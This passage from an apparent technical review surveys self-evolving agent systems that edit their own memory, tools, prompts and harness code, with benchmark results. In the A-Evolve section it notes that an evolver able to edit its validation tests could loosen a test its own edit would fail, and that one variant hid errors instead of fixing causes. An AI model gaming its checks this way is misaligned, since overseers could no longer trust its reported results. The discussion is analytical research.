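3. Evaluate. The new version answers all the training questions, and the evolver writes its log.

The evolver can return to an earlier branch, so a bad edit does not have to affect later versions. GEPA keeps several prompts for a similar reason.

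In the experiments, GPT-5.4 edited a program that ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. MemPro learned from 10% of the LoCoMo questions and was scored on the rest. Over 15 rounds, its accuracy rose from 77.33% to 84.93%. The best fixed memory, GAM, reached 80.45%, and GEPA, which could edit only prompts, reached 79.50%. On LongMemEval, MemPro scored 79.00% and GEPA 75.60%. MemPro did worse on LoCoMo when Liu and colleagues prevented it from editing code. This is better evidence for code edits than the comparison with GEPA, because the rest of the loop stayed the same.

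The edits were fairly ordinary. One made answers about dates more specific. Another combined memories differently for questions about time, counts and people, and a third made the program search longer when a question needed more evidence.

However, a program with more freedom may still miss a simple fix. Some LongMemEval questions ask what the assistant said earlier. With GPT-4o-mini, MemPro answered 60.71% of them correctly, while a plain search over the original text answered 98.21%. MemPro stored summaries, which can lose the exact wording. The evolver could have changed the code to keep the original text, but the final version still relied on summaries. With Qwen3-30B, MemPro also reached 98.21%.

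Other systems limit the risk of editing code. *M⋆* (2026) checks a new memory program before accepting it, and returns any error messages to the coding agent for repair. *MemScope* (2026) uses records of how the program ran to repair only parts of it.

### Recuris: a memory for unfinished goals

An agent can identify the right actions and still forget to take them. In one task from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the agent must return three items and exchange an e-reader. An ordinary agent discussed both requests, got the customer's confirmation and ended the conversation without processing either.

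Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, designed Recuris for this kind of failure. Its memory has four parts that the evolver can edit:

- Experiential memory is a collection of skills, such as how to find the right variant before exchanging an item.
- The working-memory specification defines how the system lists the goals of the current task. Each goal is pending, done or blocked.
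- The invocation policy decides when to show the solver a skill, and which one.
- The checkers test whether a tool's response proves that a goal is complete.

In the customer-service tasks, when the solver drafts a tool call that would change the database, the harness holds the call back and shows the solver the skill for that tool. The solver then drafts the call again. Afterwards, a checker looks for a receipt from the tool, and the goal stays pending until there is one, whatever the solver has told the customer.

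Recuris edits only what Yu and colleagues call memory, but that memory includes more than the stored text that A-MEM revises. Some of what Recuris edits would count as control code in another system.

#### From a failed step to an edit

At every step, Recuris records the list of goals, the skills it showed, the solver's action, the response, the proposed change to the list, the checkers' decisions and the new list. An ordinary trajectory has only the actions and responses, so it does not show when a skill should have appeared but didn't.

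The evolver is a separate agent, built on Claude Code, that reads the records of failed tasks. It assigns each failure to the part where an edit seems most likely to help:

- If a skill is missing or wrong, it edits the experiential memory.
- If the list left out a goal, it edits the working-memory specification.
- If a useful skill appeared too late or not at all, it edits the invocation policy.
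- If a checker rejected a completed goal or accepted an unfinished one, it edits the checker.

Yu and colleagues describe this as a choice of repair, not proof of the cause. To test the choice, they put known faults into three of the four parts and asked a model to identify the faulty one. It was right 13.0% of the time when it saw only the outcome, 37.0% with the ordinary trajectory and 64.8% with the full record. Always naming the same part would be right 33.3% of the time. Faults in the invocation policy remained hard to identify, even though the model found 38.9% of them with the full record and none without it.

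The evolver can change several parts of the memory in one round, but each edit must address a failure that the evolver assigned to that part. A gate then compares the new memory with the old one on the failed tasks and on a separate development set, which includes tasks that the agent already solves. The gate accepts the new memory only if the edits repair the failures and keep regressions within a preset limit. The development set for the retail tasks had only 12 tasks, so chance could easily decide the result. In one run, the gate rejected a memory that later scored 11.9 points above the starting memory on 86 held-out tasks.

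#### Results and where they come from

Yu and colleagues used the failures of one mid-sized model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, to develop a memory for each of three benchmarks, then gave these memories to other models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they instead adapted the memory separately to each task. The table shows average success rates in percent without and with Recuris.

| Model | τ²-Bench retail | τ²-Bench airline | SkillFlow (office and data tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
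|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 58.1 → 81.4 | 75.5 → 80.5 | 34.6 → 51.4 | 46.1 → 48.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3 → 76.1 | 79.0 → 86.0 | not tested | 83.2 → 86.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.4 → 87.9 | 89.5 → 90.5 | not tested | 84.6 → 88.4 |

Across ten models, Recuris raised the score in 35 of 37 comparisons, and in 12 of them the 95% confidence interval of the gain excluded zero. The retail scores include the 28 tasks that the evolver or the gate had used. On the other 86 tasks, Doubao gained 9 to 17 points over the starting memory in three runs, excluding one memory that the solver never used. More rounds did not always help. In one run, success rose from 54.1% to 71.5% after two accepted updates but then fell to 63.4% by the end.

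A further test on the retail tasks separated the skills from the tracking of goals, again with Doubao:

| Memory | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.1 |
| Skills only | 60.1 |
| All skills in the prompt at every turn | 65.6 |
| Goal tracking only | 82.0 |
| Recuris, with both | 83.6 |

Goal tracking accounted for nearly all of the gain. The agent without memory had already looked up most of the information it needed, but it made no change to the database in 42% of the attempts that required one. With Recuris, this fell to 16%. The solver did much better when the harness chose when to use each skill than when the solver saw the whole library and had to choose for itself.

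To check whether this gain came more from the design of Recuris than from learning, Yu and colleagues gave four other models the starting memory, which contained nothing learned. They found no measurable improvement on the retail tasks. This suggests that the edits contributed to the gain, though Doubao was not one of the four models.

Recuris helped little where tasks had less in common. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gate accepted no edits in 13 runs meant to carry lessons from one task to another. When the memory was adapted to each task between attempts, the agent solved 53 of 87 tasks within four attempts, compared with 51 when it retried with an unchanged memory. It solved 30 in a single attempt without Recuris, so nearly all of the improvement came from the extra attempts (test-time scaling).

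### What memory can and cannot fix

Memory can supply a fact that the solver lacks, a procedure that worked before or a reminder of an unfinished goal. It helps most when later tasks resemble earlier ones. A better search cannot find what the agent never stored. For example, EvolveMem's store lacked the facts needed for one group of MemBench questions.

Many failures also have causes outside the memory. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that only 26% to 40% of the failures MemPro's evolver first received could be traced to the memory system. In one round, the evolver in Recuris attributed a group of failures to the surrounding harness and proposed no edit for them because it could not change that code.

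Even a well-chosen memory depends on the solver to use it. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that in systems such as Reflexion and AWM, a stored reflection or workflow is only an input to a model that still decides every step. A routine may shorten the work, but the agent has to run the model again each time it follows one.

For the agent that can no longer read its server logs, Reflexion could keep a comment about the missing latency field. ReasoningBank might store the broader advice to check a log's format before computing figures from it. This advice could also help after the next update but would not give the field's new location. A-MEM could link a note on the new format to the old note and revise the old one to say that it applies only to earlier logs. EvolveMem could favour recent entries in the search, but this would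 be wrong for a report on last month's logs. MemPro could rewrite the memory program to store the dates when each format was in use and retrieve the entry that matches the log.

Recuris could go a little further by showing the solver a skill for reading both formats just before the solver computes the latency. A checker could also keep the report pending until every endpoint has a figure. The checker would catch a missing figure but not necessarily a wrong one, and none of these edits repairs the parser.

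## Writing new tools and training tasks

A solver with a note in its prompt or memory must still do the work each time, whereas a program can do the work for it. Some systems therefore use a *meta-agent*, an agent that builds parts for another agent, to write new tools in code and add them to the harness. Others have a model invent practice tasks and train the solver's weights on them.

### Voyager: a library of working programs

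The skill library that grows as an agent works comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced items. GPT-4 controls the character by writing programs, and Voyager keeps the ones that work:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's belongings, surroundings and past successes and failures.
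2. The system retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library, and GPT-4 writes a program that can call them.
3. The program runs. GPT-4 receives any error messages, along with messages from the game, such as that it needs two more planks.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change.
5. If the task is complete, Voyager stores the program with a searchable description. After four unsuccessful rounds of writing, it moves on to another task.

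To test the library, Wang and colleagues started the character in a new world with no belongings and gave Voyager three attempts at each of four new tasks. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but took 26 to 36 rounds on average, so the library mostly saved time on these tasks. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's skills.

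The check before storage mattered more than any other kind of feedback. Without it, Voyager found 73% fewer distinct items. However, the checker sometimes missed a success, for example by not counting spider string in the character's belongings as evidence that the character had beaten a spider. Approving a faulty program would be worse, because Voyager would store it and later skills might call it.

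The choice of tasks also mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's proposals with a random order, the agent found 93% fewer items, because some tasks were too hard to attempt early. GPT-4 also proposed a few impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

### Youtu-Agent: building an agent from a request

Voyager writes skills for its own use, whereas *Youtu-Agent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from Tencent that builds a new agent for a user. The framework produces a configuration file that lists the agent's instructions, tools, working environment and rules for managing context. It can generate this file in two ways.

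*Workflow mode* always turns the request into requirements, finds or writes the tools, writes the instructions and assembles the file, in that order. *Meta-agent mode* uses an "architect" agent that can search for a tool, create one, question the user or assemble the file, in whatever order it chooses. This suits vague requests, where a fixed sequence might start building too early.

One user asked for a summary of the day's trending papers on multi-agent systems, with their PDFs. The architect found a tool for downloading papers but none for listing the day's new ones. A sub-agent then searched the web for documentation and wrote the missing tool in Python. Each new tool comes with a description of its inputs and with unit tests, which are small programs that check its output on known cases.

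Shi and colleagues tried both modes on 80 requests that they had collected themselves:

| Measure | Workflow mode | Meta-agent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file is valid | 100% | 98.75% |
| New tools run and work as expected | 81.25% | 82.50% |
| Finished agent completes the task | 65.00% | 68.75% |

The architect led by only three tasks in the last row, so the two modes performed about equally well. The rows on tools and tasks both matter to a builder because nearly a fifth of the tools did not work, and some agents failed even with working tools.

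Youtu-Agent writes these tools before the agent has attempted anything, so it has no failures to diagnose. The framework can also learn from experience through Training-Free GRPO, but this method adds lessons to the prompt and does not change the tools.

### Test-Time Tool Evolution: making tools during the task

*Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE), a method that writes new tools while solving a problem. It is for scientific calculations, where a ready-made library can rarely cover every formula. TTE splits a problem into smaller operations and searches its library for a tool whose description matches each one. If the best match is close enough, TTE uses that tool. Otherwise a model writes a new one.

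In TTE, a new tool must have valid syntax, run without errors and pass checks specific to the subject. If it fails, TTE does not store it and falls back on direct reasoning or a one-off program. If it passes, TTE breaks it into small functions that might be useful for other problems. TTE rejects a function whose code is too similar to one already in the library, and when the library exceeds 500 functions, it removes those that are rarely used.

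These rules are a practical substitute for an ideal that would be too hard to compute. Over a sequence of problems P₁, P₂, and so on, the method would maximise

Σₜ (solved(Pₜ, Lₜ) − λ|Lₜ|)

where solved is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, |Lₜ| is the number of tools in the library, and λ is the penalty for each tool. A tool is worth keeping only if it helps with enough problems to cover its penalty.

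The main experiments started with an empty library and used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak model. The table shows accuracy and the share of new tools that TTE reused at least once, both in percent.

| Test | Reasoning in text | One-off program | Best rival tool method | TTE | Tools reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 27 | 31 | 37 | 45 | 89 |
| SciEval | 18 | 21 | 24 | 30 | 48 |
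| SciEvo | 33 | 36 | 56 | 62 | 99 |

SciEvo is the least convincing of these tests because Lu and colleagues built its tool library with TTE itself. They kept only functions that had contributed to correct answers, so TTE's tools unsurprisingly fit the problems. On SciEval, TTE never reused more than half of its tools.

Reuse was also low when TTE applied a materials science library to chemistry. Accuracy was 53.5% without tools, 56.1% with the old library and 59.5% when TTE could also add tools, but it reused only 24% of the new ones. Writing a tool can still be worthwhile if it solves the current problem, but a tool that isn't used again takes up space, and the search can return it by mistake.

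TTE also makes each task slower, because the agent has to write and check code before answering. Lu and colleagues report that models with fewer than seven billion parameters often could not write valid Python for TTE.

### AgentEvolver: inventing tasks by exploring

Voyager used GPT-4 to choose tasks as it played, without updating GPT-4's weights. Other systems generate a *curriculum*, a changing set of practice tasks, and use reinforcement learning to train the model that solves them.

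*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts with an environment that has tools but no training tasks. A language model reads a short profile of what the environment contains and what an agent can do there. It then explores, trying a few different actions before following some of them further. Another model call uses the record of this exploration to write a task that those actions would solve. In AppWorld, for example, the model might discover how to find a playlist and remove a song, which could then become the task.

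The system explores first, so it already has a solution to each task. It replays the solution in the environment and discards the task if the replay fails. It also removes near-duplicate tasks. During training, a judge compares the solver's attempt with the stored solution. Zhai and colleagues found that training barely improved the agent when the judge had neither the solution nor detailed scoring rules.

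#### Reusing experience

AgentEvolver also extracts short notes from earlier attempts. Each note describes when it applies and what to do, such as checking an API's documentation before calling it. During training, half of the attempts at each task receive relevant notes. The system deletes the notes from the training text before it updates the weights, so that the solver learns to act well without them.

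With a 14-billion-parameter model, notes alone raised the average score on two benchmarks' development tasks from 25.2% to 30.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 57.2%, and training with notes reached 65.0%. The extra gain depended on relaxing GRPO's limit on how much one update can favour an attempt, which Zhai and colleagues did for successful attempts that had used notes. With the usual limit, training with notes reached 56.7%.

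#### Giving credit to steps

A reward for the final result gives the same credit to every step, including useless ones in a successful attempt. AgentEvolver has a language model mark each step as good (+1) or bad (−1). After rescaling the marks and the final result separately, it calculates the credit for step t as

Aₜ = Σₖ₌ₜᵀ (α·mₖ + oₖ)

where mₖ is the rescaled mark for step k, oₖ is the rescaled result at the last step T and zero before it, and α sets the weight of the marks. Suppose that a successful attempt has three steps with rescaled marks of 1, −1 and 1, a rescaled result of 1, and α = 0.1. The steps' rewards are 0.1, −0.1 and 1.1. Adding each reward to those that follow gives credits of 1.1, 1.0 and 1.1, so the bad step gets slightly less.

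A larger α speeds up early learning but makes the solver depend more on the judge's marks. On AppWorld, α = 0.3 brought the score to 45% after 20 training steps, compared with 28% without marks. By the end of training, the score with α = 0.3 had fallen to 43%, while α = 0.1 reached about 59% and training without marks reached 55%.

#### What each part added

The following scores are average success rates, in percent, over eight attempts per task. BFCL v3 tests tool use over several turns of conversation.

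| Training | AppWorld, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL v3, 7B model | BFCL v3, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 18.0 | 29.8 | 41.6 |
| Invented tasks | 23.2 | 44.3 | 49.0 | 60.3 |
| Invented tasks and notes | 26.3 | 45.4 | 53.3 | 62.8 |
| Invented tasks and step credit | 25.7 | 47.8 | 56.8 | 64.9 |
| All three | 32.4 | 48.7 | 57.9 | 66.5 |

Most of the gain came from having any tasks to train on. Invented tasks were not always as good as the benchmarks' own training tasks, which brought the 14B model to 46.1% on AppWorld and 68.6% on BFCL v3. The system also relied on larger models to explore, judge attempts and mark steps, so the smaller models learned partly from stronger ones, even though Zhai and colleagues call the process self-evolution.

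### R-Zero and Agent0: tasks of middling difficulty

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one model without using a larger model or an environment to explore. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. They take turns training. The Challenger learns to write questions that are hard for the current Solver, and the Solver then learns from a selection of them.

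No answer key exists, so the Solver answers each question ten times and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

| Answers that agree | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If all ten answers agree, they earn the same reward, so the Solver learns nothing from the question under GRPO. If hardly any agree, the question may be ambiguous and the most common answer is unreliable. The Solver therefore trains only on questions with three to seven matching answers. The Challenger also loses reward for writing similar questions. For example, a question in a group of 20 similar ones, out of a batch of 100, loses 0.2.

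The formula measures agreement between attempts, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. Suppose the right answer is 14, but five attempts give 12 and three give 14. The Challenger receives the full reward, and the Solver then trains towards 12.

Even so, three rounds raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points, from 42.6. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger raised it by only 2.4 points.

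*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a code interpreter, which runs Python. The task-setter earns the same reward for middling agreement among the solver's answers, plus a reward for each call the solver makes to the interpreter, up to four. The solver also learns less from questions with low agreement, because the majority answers to them are more likely to be wrong.

The tasks became harder each round. The solver from the first round passed 64.0% of the first round's tasks, 58.5% of the second's and 51.0% of the third's, and the average number of tool calls rose from 1.65 to 2.60. An eight-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 49.2 to 58.2, compared with 54.7 for R-Zero. But access to the interpreter raised the score to 53.2 without any training, so the curriculum accounts for about five of the nine points.

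Counting tool calls is a crude way to find tasks that need a tool. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a related objection to R-Zero's formula, arguing that uncertainty shows how confused a solver is but not whether a tool would help. *SPICE* (2025) compared four rewards for the task-setter and got its best results from one based on the full spread of the solver's answers, which beat R-Zero's.

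Measuring difficulty also takes a lot of compute. R-Zero generates 8,000 candidate questions in each round and needs 80,000 answers to select among them. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) instead trains the task-setter using a predictor of difficulty that takes little compute to run. On coding tasks, this roughly doubled the share of questions in the useful range of difficulty.

### Why the gains can reverse

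R-Zero's improvement did not last. The smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed best after one round and the four-billion-parameter model after three, and both then got worse. Agent0 improved in each of its three rounds, but three rounds are too few to show that it avoids the same decline.

One possible cause is forgetting. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) notes that training controls errors only on the current questions, so the solver may lose skills it no longer practises. In its mathematical model, a curriculum that keeps one earlier problem for each new one can tolerate more training error than one without memory. Wrong majority answers could also accumulate. Wen's review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes collapse as the default when a system lacks either a good filter on its training data or a reward tied to something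 outside the model. AgentEvolver has some protection because it replays its solutions in a real environment, whereas R-Zero relies only on the Solver's vote.

### A file or a change to the weights

In the notation Aₜ = (f, Hₜ), Voyager, Youtu-Agent and TTE change the harness H, while AgentEvolver, Agent0 and R-Zero change the model f. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also lists self-training agents separately from tool-creating ones such as Voyager.

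Developers can easily inspect and remove a tool file, as they can other harness edits. They can also read the practice tasks used in training, but what the model learned from them is spread across its weights. Developers can restore an earlier copy of the model, but this also discards everything useful from the same training. The advantage of training is that the solver can use what it has learned without first finding a tool or reading a note.

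### When a tool is worth writing

A tool is most useful for a step that recurs and follows exact rules. A parsing function, for example, always gives the same output for the same log, and the solver can use it with a short call. Tests can also check it on cases the agent has not met yet. An instruction is easier to adapt for work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which fault in a log deserves attention.

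Passing tests is weaker evidence that a tool works when the same model wrote both the tool and the tests. If the model wrongly assumes that a log records seconds instead of milliseconds, the tool and the tests may contain the same mistake. Generated code can also do damage when it runs, so Lu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A correct, safe tool is still useless if the solver never calls it, and a large library can make the right tool harder to find.

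When the agent can no longer read its server logs, Youtu-Agent's architect could ask the operator where the latency field has gone and write a parser for both formats. It could then test the parser on one log from before the update and one from after. A Voyager-style loop could do much the same using the error message. But if the old parser returned a zero instead of an error, only the final check could catch the fault.

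TTE might not write a new parser, because it searches for tools by description and the old parser's description still matches the job. Each failed report would also add to the old parser's usage count, which protects it from removal. If TTE did write a replacement, the duplicate check might reject it, because the two parsers could differ by only a few lines.

A curriculum could train the solver on logs in many formats, which might also prepare it for the next update. But today's report would stay broken until the training finished. R-Zero could also fail to reward tasks that expose this failure. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the task gets no reward because the answers agree completely.

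The tested parser is the most direct repair, but an outdated instruction could still keep the solver from calling it.

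## Letting one evolver change every kind of artifact

A unified evolver can fix both a tool and the instruction that refers to it in the same edit. Some designs divide the harness into labelled parts and have the evolver follow fixed steps. Others treat the harness as one program and let a coding agent rewrite it.

### A-Evolve: three registries and four steps

A-Evolve sorts its artifacts. Lin and colleagues divide them into three registries, which are versioned collections that the evolver can change entry by entry:

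- The knowledge registry, K, holds text and structured data, such as descriptions of data formats, workflows and worked examples.
- The tool registry, T, holds executable functions. Each has defined inputs and outputs and comes with tests.
- The validation registry, V, holds the tests that an edit must pass. They include regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. V can also require a person's approval.

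The evolver can edit the tools and also use them, for example to replay a failed call. It can also edit the tests. It needs to, because a new log format requires new tests, but it could also loosen a test that its own edit would fail.

If S stands for the three registries together and D for the evidence from past attempts, one round of editing is

g = Diagnose(D, S)

p = Plan(g, S)

Δ = Update(p, S)

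c = Verify(Δ, V)

Here g is the goal of the edit, p is the plan, Δ is the edit, and c is the decision to keep it (1) or discard it (0). The plan can be to add, patch, reorganise or remove artifacts.

Take the agent that can no longer read its server logs. Suppose that K contains an instruction to read latency from the top level of each record, T contains the old parser, and V contains one test on an old log. A round could go like this:

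1. Diagnose. The evolver runs the parser on several failed logs and finds that the latency field has moved inside a nested structure. It sets the goal of reading both formats.
2. Plan. It decides to add a description of the new format to K, patch the parser in T, patch the instruction so that the solver calls the parser, and add a test on a new log to V. The instruction comes after the parser because it depends on it.
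3. Update. It writes these changes and records which failures led to each one, so that an operator can trace or undo them.
4. Verify. It runs the new parser on both logs. If either test fails, every artifact stays as it was.

### Results on AppWorld

Lin and colleagues let the evolver learn from 50 AppWorld training tasks, then tested the solver on 50 tasks from the normal test set. The evolver ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and read the attempts in batches of ten. They compared it with APE, which searches for better prompts, and AWM, which stores workflows in memory. All methods had the same compute limits for solving tasks and for learning from them. The table shows how many of the 50 test tasks each solver completed.

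| Solver | Unaided | APE (prompt) | AWM (workflow memory) | A-Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 (32%) | 15 (30%) | 23 (46%) | 32 (64%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 (42%) | 22 (44%) | 25 (50%) | 28 (56%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (56%) | 26 (52%) | 26 (52%) | 41 (82%) |
| GPT-5 | 40 (80%) | 41 (82%) | 42 (84%) | 44 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 (86%) | 40 (80%) | 44 (88%) | 45 (90%) |

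Every solver completed the most tasks with A-Evolve, but the gain over working unaided varied widely. Haiku 4.5 completed 16 more tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 completed two more, a difference that could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.5 also passed a slightly smaller average share of the tests within each task with A-Evolve than with AWM (96.5% against 97.3%).

Sonnet 4.5 had little room to improve, since it failed only seven tasks unaided. It was also the only solver that ran on the same model as the evolver. Haiku 4.5 may therefore have gained partly from the stronger model's knowledge, and not only from better use of its own failures.

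In the run with Haiku 4.5, the evolver produced 16 skills, four tools and four knowledge entries, so most of its work was text even though it could write code. AWM produced one growing file of workflow fragments, some with login details or note numbers from particular tasks. In one test task, the solver had to find film recommendations in a notes app and send them to a contact. With AWM, it took 29 steps and failed part of the task, while with A-Evolve it succeeded in eight because it had a stored procedure for logging in.

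### Removing the steps one at a time

Lin and colleagues also tested A-Evolve without individual parts of the evolver, using Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as solvers. Each removal lowered the score, though every reduced version still beat the unaided solver. Their records of the runs show what went wrong:

- Without diagnosis, the evolver worked directly from raw trajectories and tended to hide errors instead of fixing their causes. The full system noticed that the solver was sending an "email" where an app expected a "username". The resulting skill cut errors of this kind from eight per trajectory to less than one.
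- Without analysis tools, which are part of the diagnosis step, the evolver looked at one trajectory at a time. With them, it could search all the records. It found that 18 of 20 training tasks contained calls that an app had refused because the solver was not properly logged in.
- Without planning, the evolver tried to write a skill before the tool that the skill needed existed, or made up the tool's inputs. It ended up with no tools and no structured skills, only loose notes.
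- Without verification, it installed two broken tools. One called a function that did not exist, so the solver wasted a step before going back to manual exploration.

Removing verification did the most damage. But Lin and colleagues' verifier does less than their framework describes. It checks that the code is valid Python, that skill files have the right format and that tools run safely in isolation. These checks can catch a tool that crashes, but not an edit that breaks a task the solver used to complete. The experiment is good evidence for rejecting defective files, but it did not test the value of regression testing.

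For the log reader, this verifier would accept a parser that runs without errors but returns seconds instead of milliseconds, or one that handles the new format but silently skips last month's logs.

### One harness for different kinds of task

*HarnessX* (2026) adds stricter limits on where an edit can act. Its harness consists of small components attached to eight points in the agent's run, such as before a model call or after a tool returns. Each point permits only certain changes. For example, a component that runs after a tool call can alter the result, but one that runs at the end of a step can only read. The system stops at once if a component breaks these rules. These limits make it easier to replace one component without disturbing the others, although a permitted change can still be bad.

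The evolver condenses the trajectories, plans changes, writes them and criticises them before a fixed gate accepts or rejects them. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was 14.5 percentage points, and 14 of the 15 improved. The weakest model had the largest gain, 44 points, on a set of simulated household tasks.

On GAIA, whose tasks differ widely, a single shared harness stopped improving. Keeping separate variants for different tasks restarted the improvement, with a gain of 13.6 points over 15 rounds. An edit that helps with one kind of task can hurt another, and this conflict remains even with a wider choice of edits.

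### Meta-Harness: searching with the full history

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, impose much less structure. Their evolver is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It works with a folder that contains the code, scores and trajectories of every harness tried so far. Each harness is a single Python program that controls the prompts, retrieval, memory and order of model calls. A round has three steps:

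1. The evolver searches the folder and writes one or more new harnesses. It can adjust an old one or start again.
2. A short test checks that each new program runs.
3. The system scores the working programs on a set of search tasks and saves the code, scores and trajectories, however bad the result.

At the end, the system returns the Pareto front, the harnesses with the best trade-offs between accuracy and the amount of text the solver must read. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The search has no gate that rejects harnesses for low scores, because nobody is using them yet and a failure is useful evidence for the next round.

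The history is too long to fit in a prompt, so the evolver searches it with ordinary search commands. Testing one harness can produce up to ten million tokens of records, whereas Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier text optimizers used between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step. In the Terminal-Bench run, the evolver read a median of 82 files per round, mostly old code and trajectories in about equal numbers, plus some score files.

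Access to the trajectories made a large difference in a test on text classification:

| What the evolver could read | Median accuracy of its harnesses (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and trajectories | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The summaries provided almost none of the benefit that the trajectories did. These scores come from the tasks used during the search, so they are useful for comparing the three versions but probably overstate how well the best harness would do on new tasks.

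#### Results on held-out tasks

The classification harness that Lee and colleagues selected lists every possible answer, shows a relevant example of each, and then adds pairs of similar cases with different answers. On held-out tasks, it scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and used less than a quarter as much added text. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry task, the harness did slightly worse than ACE. It had the best average on nine datasets not used in the search, with 73.1% against 70.2% for ACE.

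In mathematics, Meta-Harness searched for a way to retrieve useful examples from more than 500,000 solved problems. The retrieval program it found raised average accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems from 34.1% to 38.8% across five models, including one used during the search. A standard keyword search reached 37.5%, and retrieving five examples by meaning reached 38.1%. The program beat these simple methods by only 1.3 and 0.7 points, though it was more consistent across models.

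#### Six failures before a success

Lee and colleagues ran the search and the final evaluation on the same 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the scores below are not held-out results. With Opus 4.6 as the solver, the best harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the strong hand-built harness it extended. With Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 35.5% for Goose, the best previous agent with that model. They inspected the code for answers to particular tasks, but this would not rule out a general design that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

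The starting harness scored 64.4% in the search, and the first two attempts to improve it scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Each attempt made a different repair to the control code, but both also included an instruction for the solver to clean up after its work. The evolver compared the two failures and concluded that the solver was deleting files it still needed. It then tested the repairs without the cleanup instruction, and the score rose to 63.3%.

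Three more changes to the control code and prompt lowered the score. On the seventh attempt, the evolver left the existing logic alone and added a command that runs before the solver starts and lists the available files, programming languages and package managers. The harness puts this list in the first prompt, so the solver doesn't have to spend its first few steps finding out what the machine contains. The change took about 80 lines of code. An evolver that saw only the latest score would have had great difficulty connecting the first two failures.

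### Self-Harness: the solver's own model makes the edits

A strong outside evolver may be expensive or unavailable, and it may wrongly predict how a different model behaves. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the solver's own model as the evolver. This evolver can change the instructions, tools, skills, sub-agents and runtime rules, but only at places the designers have marked in one file.

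The system first runs the solver on a set of learning tasks and groups the failures. It puts two failures in the same group only if they have the same final error, the same kind of behaviour behind it, and the same causal link between the behaviour and the error. Two timeouts, for instance, may need different repairs if the solver was waiting for a download in one and repeating a failed command in the other. The model then writes several different small edits, each aimed at one group.

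A gate tests each edit on the learning tasks and on a second set that the evolver never sees. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of tasks passed on the two sets, the gate accepts the edit only when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

The system rejects an edit that gains ten tasks on one set but loses one on the other. It merges all the accepted edits into the next harness without first testing them together, so two edits that help separately could still interfere with each other.

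The table shows success rates on the second set before and after the edits, in percent, averaged over two attempts per task.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All nine scores rose. The smallest gain, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, was one more success in 66 attempts. The gate used the second set, which the paper calls "held-out", to choose the edits, so it is a validation set and the final scores are probably somewhat too high. The starting harness was also deliberately minimal, with a short prompt and basic file and command-line tools, so there were easy improvements to find.

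The edits addressed the ways each model tended to fail. MiniMax M2.5 often explored for too long and left no output, so its new harness includes instructions to create the required file early and to change course after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B once deleted the script it was supposed to deliver after failing to edit it. Its harness now responds to a tool error with a reminder to restore any missing file. As in A-Evolve, many of the edits were instructions, although some also changed when the model sees them.

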